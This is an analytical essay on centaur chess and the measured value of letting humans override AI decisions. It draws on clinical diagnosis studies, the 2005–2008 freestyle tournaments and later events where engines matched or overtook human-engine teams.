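# Centaur chess and the value of human override as AI improves

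## What a human override is and how its value is counted

In centaur chess, people and computer programs play as a team, and a person makes the final choice of every move. The former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced it in 1998 under the name "advanced chess". In the mid-2000s such teams beat strong programs playing alone, but within about a decade the person's contribution to that advantage had become hard to detect. Writers on AI still cite the game on both sides of the debate over whether people will stay useful alongside capable machines.

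The same question of whether the power to override improves results comes up wherever a person may overrule a machine that is usually right. For example, a hospital may have a program that reads scans and gets about 80 in 100 of them right. A radiologist sees the program's answer and may replace it with her own. She will catch some of the program's mistakes and occasionally reject a correct answer. Whether patients gain depends on how often each happens and how much each matters, so knowing her accuracy and the program's accuracy separately isn't enough to tell.

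### Engines, centaurs and ratings

An engine is a program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. A centaur is a team of one or more people and one or more engines in which a person makes the final choice. In freestyle chess, players may use any help during the game, including engines, databases of earlier games and other people. Centaurs, engines playing alone and grandmasters can all enter the same freestyle event. Two American amateurs won a well-known one in 2005.

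An override is a human decision that replaces what the AI would have done. In chess, for example, the engine would have moved a bishop, but the person moves a rook. Many overrides are small. The engine scores two or three moves as about equal, and the person picks one it did not rank first.

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw counting one half. The course notes for University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) derive the formula from betting odds:

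$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings and $E_A$ is player A's expected score per game. If A is rated 200 points above B, the power of ten is about 0.316 and $E_A$ is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The World Chess Federation's conversion table, FIDE (2023), also gives 0.76 for any gap between 198 and 206 points. Over 100 games, that might mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

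Ratings are only comparable within a pool of players who have played one another, so subtracting an engine's rating on one list from a centaur's rating on another server does not measure the human's contribution. Draws also make that contribution harder to measure. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* examines nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900 and finds that evenly matched engines drew between 46 and 84 percent of the time, with more draws at higher ratings. It also estimates that having the white pieces is worth about 35 points among strong human players. A person who added 35 points to an engine's rating would raise its expected score against an opponent equal to the engine alone from 0.50 to 0.55, a difference that is easy to miss in a short tournament with many draws.

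### Better than the person, or better than both

Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some researchers call "synergy", is stricter and requires the person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it in terms of error, requiring the team's error to be lower than both the person's and the AI's.

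An experiment used as an illustration in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows how much the two standards can differ. The experimenters gave people from one participant pool several tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.

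A study that compares only people with and without AI can establish augmentation but not complementarity, however many participants it has, because it lacks one of the two scores that the team must beat. That score comes from the AI-alone arm, the part of an experiment in which the AI's decisions stand without human change. Without that arm, both tasks in this experiment would look like successes, and the hotel reviews would look like the bigger one, with a gain of 14 points against 9. Comparing the results with the AI's own 73 percent shows that the bird watchers beat both baselines, while the people judging hotel reviews scored four points below the AI alone.

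Most experiments don't measure how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those effects came with that measurement. Across the whole set, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the teams did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

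That second figure is somewhat uncertain because researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't, and because AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this analysis, with people checking 30 papers at each stage. Still, the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. It found a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the person or the AI working alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems in that earlier set, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the shortfall is largely a finding about human override.

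Measuring only augmentation is reasonable where the law or professional ethics rules out full automation, because the hospital can then choose only between a doctor with the program and a doctor without it. But a study that leaves out the AI-alone comparison is not evidence that the doctor improves on the program.

### The value of override per case

Measured against the AI acting alone, the value of letting a person overrule it is

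$$V = p_c L_c - p_s L_s - k$$

A correcting override turns a wrong AI decision into a right one. It occurs with probability $p_c$ per case and averts an average loss of $L_c$. A spoiling override turns a right AI decision into a wrong one. It occurs with probability $p_s$ per case and causes an average loss of $L_s$. The last term, $k$, is the cost per case of keeping the person, in pay, delay, training and attention. All the losses and costs must be in the same unit, such as money, rating points or patients harmed.

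An override that swaps one wrong answer for another counts under neither probability, and neither does a missed correction, where the person lets the AI's error stand. A missed correction gives the same result as the AI alone, but the hospital has still paid $k$. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways in which people can make their review a net loss. They reject correct output because they don't understand it, step in where the AI is already better, and grow less watchful after a long run of accurate answers.

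Two clinical data sets illustrate the formula. Both come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which reanalyzed seven studies with a common design. Each clinician gave a diagnosis unaided, saw the AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. Every case therefore has a result for the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. The override counts below include every final decision that differed from the AI's.

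| | Knee MRI, simulated AI | Colorectal endoscopy, real AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Person alone correct | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone correct | 80% | 73% |
| Person with AI correct | 77% | 80% |
| Correcting overrides | 203 | 1,199 |
| Spoiling overrides | 249 | 424 |
| $p_c - p_s$ | −0.030 | +0.073 |

If every error is equally bad and the person costs nothing, $V$ is $p_c - p_s$, which equals the team's accuracy minus the accuracy of the AI alone. The radiologists' overrides in the knee study led to a net loss of three correct diagnoses per hundred, while overrides in the endoscopy study led to a net gain of seven.

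The knee radiologists corrected 203 of the AI's 306 errors, about two thirds, and spoiled only a fifth of its correct answers. But the AI had 1,242 correct answers, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected. The endoscopists corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors, 42 percent, but improved on the AI's accuracy because they spoiled only 5.5 percent of its correct answers. Since $p_c$ can never exceed the AI's error rate, a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, so above some level of capability, the crossover point, the AI does better alone.

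Assuming equal stakes simplifies the calculation, but dropping that assumption can change the sign of the result. With $k$ still at zero, the knee radiologists break even if the errors they removed were on average 1.23 times as harmful as the errors they introduced (249 divided by 203). That could easily hold if they mostly caught missed lesions and mostly added false alarms, but the errors they introduced could as easily be the more harmful ones. A hospital can't determine which case it is in from accuracy figures alone.

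The cost term, $k$, gets too little attention. Ferrario and colleagues criticize the usual pass-or-fail test of complementarity because it ignores both the size of the gain and the effort needed to get it. A tiny improvement that doubles the time per case therefore counts the same as a large one that adds little time. In the endoscopy example, the person is worth keeping on these grounds only if $k$ is less than about seven wrong diagnoses per hundred cases.

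A positive $V$ means that the team beats the AI alone, which is not quite the same as complementarity. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity amounts to two inequalities. The first, rearranged, is $p_c > p_s$, and the second compares the team with the person alone. An expert working with a poor program can satisfy the first and fail the second: she improves on the program, but it leads her to abandon enough correct answers that she would do better without it. This hazard was present even in the successful case above, where endoscopists abandoned a correct first opinion for the AI's wrong one 540 times. They still beat their own unaided score because they also took 827 correct answers from the AI.

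$V$ can be calculated only after the fact, because someone has to know the right answer to sort overrides into correcting and spoiling ones. A hospital can use $V$ to set policy, but a radiologist can't determine from it whether to overrule the program on the scan in front of her.

### Three reasons for keeping a person

The most familiar reason to let a person override an AI is to get better average results. This requires that, across ordinary cases, her corrections improve results more than her mistakes worsen them, by enough to cover her cost. Trials can test this directly if one arm uses the AI alone.

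Protection against rare failures is a separate reason to keep a human override, and it can hold even when the first reason doesn't. An adaptive reserve is a group of people kept able to step in when a machine meets a situation it was not built or trained for. They need not review every decision, and they may add nothing on an ordinary day. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on why rules put people into automated decisions, similarly distinguishes "corrective" roles, in which a person fixes errors, from "resilience" roles, in which a person serves as a backstop when the system breaks down.

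The same formula covers the reserve, but with very different numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a program fails badly once in 100,000 cases, that each such failure does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary errors, and that a person on hand would stop half of them. Then $p_c L_c$ for these failures alone is 0.05 ordinary errors per case, enough to outweigh the loss of 0.03 in the knee study. A trial as large as that one would have about a 1.5 percent chance of including such a failure. Without one, it would show a negative value for override even though its observations were accurate. Protection against rare failures is still a matter of performance, and people can measure it by staging failures or keeping records over very long periods, but not with a standard test set. The argument also depends heavily on guesses about frequency and harm, and on the assumption that the person will still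 be competent when a failure occurs.

The remaining reason for a human override is authority or accountability. A patient may be owed a decision by someone who can explain it and answer for it, and a defendant may be owed a human judge. Counting correct and incorrect outcomes cannot establish or refute these claims, because they concern who is entitled to decide. Crootof and colleagues list justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles separately from corrective and resilience roles. Accountability can also affect performance. If doctors who must sign their names check scans more carefully, $p_c$ goes up, and that benefit belongs under the first reason.

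A trial can measure what a hospital gives up by keeping a human override. If the knee figures held in practice, a hospital that insisted on the radiologist's final word for reasons of accountability would accept about three more wrong diagnoses per hundred than the program would make alone, plus the cost of her time. Patients and legislators might reasonably disagree about whether accountability is worth this, and more accuracy data would not settle the disagreement.

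## How human-engine teams won at chess, 1998 to 2008

Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he next wanted to try having people and machines play as partners, to reach the highest level of chess ever played. The first such match was held in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a computer at the board and an hour per game, and the match ended in a 3–3 draw.

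Weeks earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in quick games without computers, according to Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, a newspaper column. At León, Kasparov led 2½–1½ after four games (The Independent, 1998), and Topalov levelled the match in the last two. The two results weakly suggest that the engines cancelled most of Kasparov's superiority by catching Topalov's tactical mistakes, but they cover only ten games, played at two different speeds. Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, called the exercise "utterly futile" and thought the only decent game was the five-minute play-off, which Kasparov won without a computer.

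A year later Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 at León. Both players had identical computers and a choice of four engines. Speelman (1999), in *Chess*, attributed the lopsided score to Anand's ease with computers as well as his greater playing strength. By 2003 the organisers had dropped computer assistance (ChessBase, *A hand for Topalov*, 2003). Every side at León included a grandmaster, so the matches could not show whether a grandmaster with an engine played better than the engine alone.

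### Eight open tournaments

The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 added engines playing alone to the comparison. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for the tournaments, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* organised them on ChessBase's Playchess server. Anyone could enter from home. Most of the eight events had an open main tournament, with between 43 and about 150 entrants, followed by a final for the best few.

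| Final or last round | Winner | What the team consisted of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2005 | ZackS | Two American amateurs with three home computers, mainly running Shredder 8 and Fritz 8 |
| April 2006 | Zor_champ | The Hydra project in the United Arab Emirates, with its own engine on special multiprocessor hardware |
| July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, with grandmaster Michal Krasenkow and international master Iweta Radziewicz |
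| October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, strong correspondence players, with up to four computers running Rybka, Shredder and Loop |
| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a Danish club player, with two copies of Rybka, one on a borrowed four-core machine |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich and Iweta Rajlich (formerly Radziewicz), with Rybka |
| September 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams and other computer-chess specialists |
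| April 2008 | Ultima | An Italian entry, widely taken to be the correspondence player Eros Riccio |

Some of these people were very good at ordinary chess and others hardly played it. Chytilek and both Rajlichs were international masters, the title below grandmaster. Williams and his teammates had no chess ratings, yet The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess* credits him with 23 wins and one loss in 51 games over four freestyle tournaments.

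### How ZackS won in 2005

ZackS was the playing name of Steven Cramton, a 28-year-old soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398. Some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games, according to the Elo formula.

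ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8, finishing a point ahead both times. In the four-game final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½–1½, though Dobrov also had computers, and a colleague rated above 2600 to help him. Spectators suspected that ZackS was secretly getting help from a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov. Kasparov told ChessBase that he had not been involved and that the rules would have allowed it.

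*PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (ChessBase, 2005) gives the winners' own account of their method. For each move, they first listed candidates, usually three or fewer, from their experience of similar positions or from the moves on which their engines agreed. They then split the list and analysed different lines separately. When either found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the lines in Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

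When the engines disagreed, they could draw on long familiarity with how each program evaluated particular kinds of position. They describe no voting rule for these cases. Stephen had played over 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server, and in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) he called this his main qualification for the event.

The third game of the final shows how the method worked. Dobrov had found a good answer to their first-choice opening with White, so they switched to a backup that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of engine games. They also chose the order of their early moves to avoid a rarer move that might have made Dobrov stop and think, since he might then have found the reply they least wanted. On move 16 they made a pawn advance that was not in opening books, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game a few months before.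 By then they had more time on the clock than they had started with, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

On move 23, Cramton and Stephen overrode their engines, nearly all of which ranked a quiet pawn move first. They moved their queen instead, because they expected Dobrov to have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. They played the pawn move one turn later. Soon afterwards they opened up the other side of the board, while Fritz 8 still rated Black's position as slightly better. By move 34, almost any engine showed a forced win for White.

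This account comes from the winners, and nobody replayed the game with the engines' first choice on move 23. That move might also have won, so even in this well-documented case, nobody can say whether the override corrected a mistake or made no difference.

The same method could also go wrong. In their match against Joerg Blauert, an international master who played as Rentner2, they spent a long time on one complicated position without reaching a conclusion, chose a poor move and nearly lost. In the next game they had him in trouble, but argued about how to continue and missed the best line. They still won the match.

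### What a person could add

Engines of this period calculated far better than any human, so humans contributed in other ways, largely by knowing when to distrust the engine. In *Freestyle Chess* (Nickel, 2007), Nielsen, who won the fifth event, explains why he used only one engine. Different engines find different strong moves, but their output needs interpreting, and he thought a person who knew one engine's blind spots would gain little from consulting others. The Xakru team also won, using three engines, so the number of engines probably mattered less than how well the operator knew them.

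A person could also direct the search, whereas an engine playing alone had to divide its time by a fixed method. Nielsen had one copy of Rybka follow the best line as deeply as possible on the fast machine, and another list the best two to four moves on his own computer. He could see at a glance how many alternatives deserved a closer look, then analyze the ones he chose more deeply.

Human guidance helped because engines could only look a limited number of moves ahead, a limit called the horizon. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a first-round game in the final between Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running alone on 32 processors, and a centaur called Flyingfatman. The centaur steered into a sharp line of the Sicilian Defence and on move 21 played a relatively new move that took the machine out of its stored openings. The machine kept playing quickly.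 Three moves later, Flyingfatman made a bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice on move 30, which was still beyond the machine's horizon. Mission Control spent 11 minutes on move 26 and resigned shortly afterwards.

Opening preparation was probably the largest human contribution. Both entries that reached the fifth final as engines playing alone switched to centaur play there, and Nickel thought they did so because they feared special preparation by the centaurs. Williams's team, which came second, had spent years on its collection of opening moves but said that the collection decided none of its games. The team used it to get safely to the middlegame, where Williams could work with the engines.

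Long-term planning mattered most in slow positions. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in these events as Ciron, borrowed an eight-core computer for the fifth final. He found that it helped less in quiet positions, where he still had to work out a plan himself. Chytilek, of Xakru, tried to keep as much "fog" on the board as he could, to reach positions where engine evaluations were a poor guide.

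All of this took time. The organisers had cut the allowance for the second event to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, but then planned to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds so that people could play "a more constructive role", according to Nickel in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. A person who used the time badly was a liability. Blauert repeatedly ran short of time in the fourth final, and in the sixth he lost on time in a drawish position. In the third final, a Dutch entrant turned an equal position into a lost one by dropping a piece on the wrong square with his mouse, according to Nickel (2006) in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*. These were also spoiling overrides, although unintentional.

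### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from ZackS that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", which has become the best-known sentence about centaur chess. He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The first event fits the first half of the claim. The Hydra project entered two of its machines, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Zor_champ ran on 16 processors with no human involvement and scored 3½ out of 8. Ares01 ran on 32 processors and scored 4, but people intervened in its games, so its failure isn't evidence of how strong computers perform alone. The Hydra team blamed a new version of the program, which they had installed two days before and not fully tested.

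Ten months later Hydra won. Rajlich, working with his own engine Rybka, came second, and a copy of Rybka playing unassisted came third. ChessBase's coverage describes the Hydra entry both as a program and as a team, so it is unclear how much people shaped its moves this time. Either way, a very strong machine had beaten a field full of skilled centaurs, in faster games that left people less time to think.

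The later events favour centaurs, though by less than the list of winners suggests. Nielsen estimated that engines playing alone made up 30 to 50 percent of the field in the fourth event's main tournament, yet they took only two of the ten places in the final. He took this as evidence that play at the highest level needed something extra from a person. If engines were 50 percent of the field and as likely to qualify as centaurs, two or fewer would reach the final about 5 percent of the time. If they were 30 percent, it would happen about 38 percent of the time, and the result would not support his claim. The two qualifying engines shared third place, and one of them was the only unbeaten entry in the final. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, called the result a clear but lucky win for the centaurs, because the other engine would have tied for first if it had won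 its last game instead of losing it.

The sixth event, in June 2007, was closer still. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, and five of the ten qualifiers were engine-only entries (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). Mission Control came first in the qualifying stage with 6½ out of 8, but finished sixth in the final with 4 out of 9. Rajlich's team won the final with 6. Nickel credited the centaurs' opening preparation, which may well be right, and the game against Flyingfatman supports it. But the two-point gap could also be chance, because at the final's draw rate of 62 percent, two equally strong players would finish two or more points apart about one time in five.

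The second half of Kasparov's claim, that a better process beats a stronger player, has mixed support. No grandmaster reached 5½ points, roughly the score needed to qualify, in the sixth event's main tournament. The Ukrainian grandmaster Yuri Solodovnichenko came ninth of ten in the fifth final, though on slower hardware than many of his rivals. But Rajlich's team won twice with titled players, and ZackS's three fellow semi-finalists in 2005 were all grandmasters. Skill at ordinary chess clearly wasn't enough, but the results don't show that it was worthless.

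ZackS's later record also weakens the claim. The two men shared third place in the fourth event under another name and came seventh in the final of the fifth. ZackS finished 54th in the main tournament of the sixth and ranked 33rd, after 65 games, on the freestyle rating list published after that event. Other entrants may have copied the method or bought better hardware, or the first win may have owed a good deal to luck, as a surprising result from one tournament often does.

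Kasparov inferred that ZackS had the better process from the fact that ZackS won, so the win cannot also be evidence that process is what matters. A test would have to define a good process beforehand and then see who wins. The description "weak human" is also accurate only for chess without a computer. The two men had experience of thousands of engine games and were specialists in computer-assisted chess, while many of the grandmasters were new to it.

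### Measuring the moves instead of the results

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to get around the shortage of games by grading the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used Stockfish 4, an engine released that August, to analyze each position to a depth of 19 half-moves. Each data point was one entrant's performance over at least 100 moves. He took 850 of these performances from all eight PAL/CSS freestyle events and compared them with 849 engine performances from 2005 to 2008, half from international computer tournaments and half from long matches between engines run by a testing group called CEGT.

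He used three measures. The first was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice. The second was the average error per move, or how much worse the chosen move was than Stockfish's choice, measured in pawns. The third adjusted that error for how one-sided the position was, because people, and to a slightly lesser extent engines, make larger errors when one side is ahead. He left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

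Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places for matching moves, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They supplied half of the data, so an even split would have given them 50 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly less than an even share of the top places.

The measures can disagree because the match rate ignores how much is lost on the moves that don't match. For example, a centaur that matched Stockfish on 60 moves in 100 and lost a quarter of a pawn on each of the others would have an average error of 0.10 pawns. An engine that matched on only 55 but lost 0.18 pawns on each of the others would average about 0.08. The centaur would match more often but play worse on average, by Stockfish's evaluation. Time trouble and mouse slips could produce that pattern, because they make a few moves much worse and don't affect the rest. So could moves that were better than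 Stockfish could recognise at that depth. Regan's figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

Thinking time may also be part of the explanation. Regan traces freestyle's weaker results on error to the CEGT matches, where engines scored much better on error than in other computer events. The CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while most freestyle players had one hour for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move.

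Regan acknowledges several biases in his study. An earlier version used Rybka 3 as the judge, and many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so part of their high score could have come from the similarity between the programs. Using Stockfish 4 largely removes that problem, because only its forerunner, Glaurung, existed at the time of the tournaments. A wider comparison is biased against freestyle because it includes newer, stronger engines from the five years after the last event, but freestyle teams still matched the judge's moves more often. The judge also had less time than the players, rarely spending more than 20 seconds on a move. Regan argues that it can still measure the overall quality of play, just as a net can compare how many particles two bodies of water hold even if most of them slip through.

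The 85 places out of 100 are the best evidence from the period that freestyle play had some quality that engine play lacked. They are weaker evidence about the value of human override, because the 850 performances include many by engines playing alone. The figure therefore compares freestyle events with engine events rather than centaurs with engines.

### What these events could not show

None of the eight tournaments measured the value of human override, partly because entrants used unequal hardware. In the third final, some teams had machines that could run eight calculations at once, while others had ordinary computers. Nielsen doubted that he would have had much chance in the fourth final without the hardware Rajlich lent him. The fairest comparison is from the second event, where Rybka with its author finished one place above Rybka without him, though nothing guaranteed that their machines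 were equal.

Even with equal machines, the finals, at seven or nine games, were too short to measure what the human added. With 62 percent of games drawn, a person who added 35 Elo points to an engine would need to play about 150 games for the gain to reach two standard errors.

Entrants also chose whether to play as centaurs or let the engine play alone. Those who believed they could improve on their engine played as centaurs, which could make centaurs look good even if the average person would have made the engine worse. Some entrants also switched mid-tournament. Dennis Breder, an international master, played only two of his nine games in the sixth final as a centaur, yet Nickel counted him among the centaurs who dominated it.

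Even "engine alone" entries relied on human preparation. Jagannathan, the man behind Mission Control, attributed its improvement in the sixth event partly to better opening preparation. Nebula, the engine that nearly tied for first in the fourth event, often played about 25 moves from a collection compiled by people before it had to calculate. Comparing such an entry with a centaur tests whether a person should intervene during the game, but does not measure the human work done beforehand.

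The organisers disabled engine-only play from the seventh PAL/CSS event on. Entrants argued over the decision in *7th Freestyle Tournament starts on Friday 7th September*, an online discussion in which one called it "very poor" and said it took away what was unique about freestyle. The organisers made the change because automatic play had caused crashes and disconnections that took up most of the tournament director's time. But it came three months after an engine playing alone had won a main tournament, and it left the last two PAL/CSS events with no engine-only entrants to compare with the human-engine teams.

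## How the human contribution to chess shrank

Engines kept improving after the PAL/CSS series ended in 2008. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess, said it was getting hard to see any major advantage centaurs had over engines playing alone. He doubted that centaurs would keep a significant advantage for much longer.

### Centaurs against engines in 2014

The InfinityChess server's Freestyle Battle, which began in February 2014, could test Cowen's doubts. The 30 invited entrants each played all the others over two months, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before every round, entrants chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counts 16 entrants who always played as centaurs, nine who usually did, three who usually let an engine play by itself and two who always did. After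 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs and unaided engines had played each other 96 times.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The overall score corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points, but the centaurs had the white pieces in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting their White and Black results equally lowers the score to 54 percent, or about 31 points. Two equally strong groups would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

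The centaurs' whole lead came from games against Stockfish and Houdini, which anyone could download. They only broke even against Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with at least 16 processor cores. Nickel thought hardware probably explained Cryptic's good results in engine-only tournaments. If it also explains the even score against centaurs, a more powerful computer could already make up for the lack of a human partner, though 30 games is weak evidence.

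Nickel concluded that centaurs owed their edge mainly to the opening, because they won 20 of their 24 games with White and scored below 50 percent with Black. But White has an advantage whoever is playing, and the engines also won nine of their 13 games with White, so the figures are consistent with his explanation but don't support it strongly.

A game from round nine shows how a person could still improve on the engines, and how easily he could fail to. Erdogan Günes, playing Black as a centaur, had a winning queen check on move 34. His engines scored it as roughly a draw. He trusted their evaluations and, after three and a half minutes, chose a different move that led to a level endgame. In Nickel's later tests on a four-core machine, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check, and Houdini needed 80 minutes. But when the tester entered the check and the next three obvious half-moves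 by hand, Stockfish found the decisive rook sacrifice in about half a minute. A person who only suspected that the check was worth examining could have saved the engine most of its search time.

Anson Williams's team, Intagrand, won the Freestyle Battle with 20½ points from 29 games, according to the final table in The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). The team had four members, including a specialist in opening databases. The runner-up, Alvin Alcala, finished a point behind. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes him as competing alone, partly on rented machines.

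### An engine in first place in 2017

An engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, held in April and May 2017 on the same server with another $20,000 in prizes. The best centaur, a German correspondence player named Roland del Rio who used the name Thomas_A_Anderson, finished third.

Engines finished ahead here only on a technicality, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that they had overtaken centaurs. In TalkChess' *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion among entrants, del Rio explains that he placed third only because of the tie-break, which gave him no credit for his first-round game because his opponent had later left the tournament. Engines also made up most of the field. Shortly before registration closed, about 60 players had signed up and roughly a third of them were freestylers, according to a post in TalkChess' *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. If that split held and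 every entry was equally strong, engines had about a 44 percent chance of taking the top two places.

The players' accounts of the 781 games are more informative than the standings. Thomas Zipproth, who had computed his own library of opening moves, wrote on TalkChess that most wins came from errors in prepared openings or from games against a small group of weak entrants. Some of the weakest had played mostly as centaurs. Juan Molina, who had finished sixth in 2014, still believed that a centaur played better than an engine, but he thought the difference was now too small to matter and that playing as a centaur had become a question of style.

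Patrik Schoupal, who had been a leading centaur for ten years, was more pessimistic. He wrote in the same TalkChess thread that engines could now draw a game on their own, and that a person could no longer suggest anything they had not already found. He was considering giving up the game. Another entrant, Jef Kaan, disagreed and said he could still outplay Stockfish by exploiting its positional flaws. Molina looked at what he took to be Kaan's two wins and found that the opponent's prepared opening had gone wrong in both. These are opinions rather than measurements, but Schoupal had little reason to play down a skill he had spent a decade building.

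Kasparov took the opposite view in an interview with Cowen published on 10 May 2017, during the Ultimate Challenge. He said he was confident that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the top supercomputers. That condition makes his claim hard to refute, because anyone can blame a centaur's defeat on the operator. The claim has the same weakness as his earlier inference that ZackS must have had the better process because ZackS won. Kasparov and Molina may not have disagreed about the facts, since a very good operator might improve on an engine by too little to show up in tournament results.

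### Nothing to add, or nothing left to win

Schoupal's complaint combines two explanations of why the human player had become irrelevant. The player may no longer see anything the engine misses. Or the player may still sometimes see better moves, but they don't change the result because the engine's own moves are already good enough to draw.

In the TalkChess discussion, Nelson Hernandez of the Intagrand team set out the logic of the second explanation. If chess is a draw with best play, nobody can win unless the opponent makes a mistake. He distinguished suboptimal moves, which make the task longer or harder but don't change the result, from inferior moves, which turn a draw into a loss or a win into a draw. A person who replaces an engine's suboptimal moves with better ones plays better chess than the engine but gets the same score. In the formula for the value of override, $p_c$ is above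 zero, but the loss averted, $L_c$, is zero.

A high draw rate also limits how much a person can gain by correcting an engine's moves, even if they prevent every loss. When equal opponents draw 40 games in 100, each loses 30, so turning all of those losses into draws would gain 15 points. When they draw 90, each loses five, so turning those losses into draws would gain only two and a half.

Freestyle chess was moving towards that second case. About 62 percent of games in the sixth PAL/CSS final in 2007 were draws. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, the figure was about 67 percent overall and 72.5 percent when centaurs played each other. In August 2017, an engine tournament on the same server passed 90 percent, for the first time as far as Molina could remember, even though entrants had only 12 minutes per game plus a second per move. These events had different formats and entrants, so the figures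 are better evidence that the draw rate rose than of how fast it rose. Kaan saw a similar problem in correspondence chess, which he also played and where players can use several engines, combine them with their own knowledge and spend days on a move.

Tournaments could separate the two explanations by starting games from less balanced positions, so that fewer end in draws. Zipproth suggested the King's Gambit and the Benko Gambit, risky openings that don't lose by force. Del Rio wanted to draw starting positions at random from a large pool, so that players couldn't prepare for them, and have opponents play each position twice with colours reversed. Both proposals were meant to make tournaments more exciting, but they would also test the value of override. If centaurs scored no better than engines even when many games had a winner, the person would very probably be adding nothing.

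Academic researchers have paid little attention to the question since. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that human–AI collaboration was among the less explored subjects.

The choice between these explanations hardly matters to someone who only wants to win at chess, because either way the human adds almost nothing to the score and still costs $k$. But it is very important for anyone applying the chess result to other work. If the human's corrections merely fail to show up in the score because play is near perfect, the same corrections could still be valuable in a field where every error does harm.

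### Which human skills still mattered

Nobody in these tournaments measured which people made good centaurs, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) examines that question with a larger set of games. It draws on the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, identifies 112 players who belonged to the World Chess Federation, and compares how the same people did in three kinds of chess. The main analysis covers 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games, and 122 engine games, in which people chose and set up the engines but did not intervene during play.

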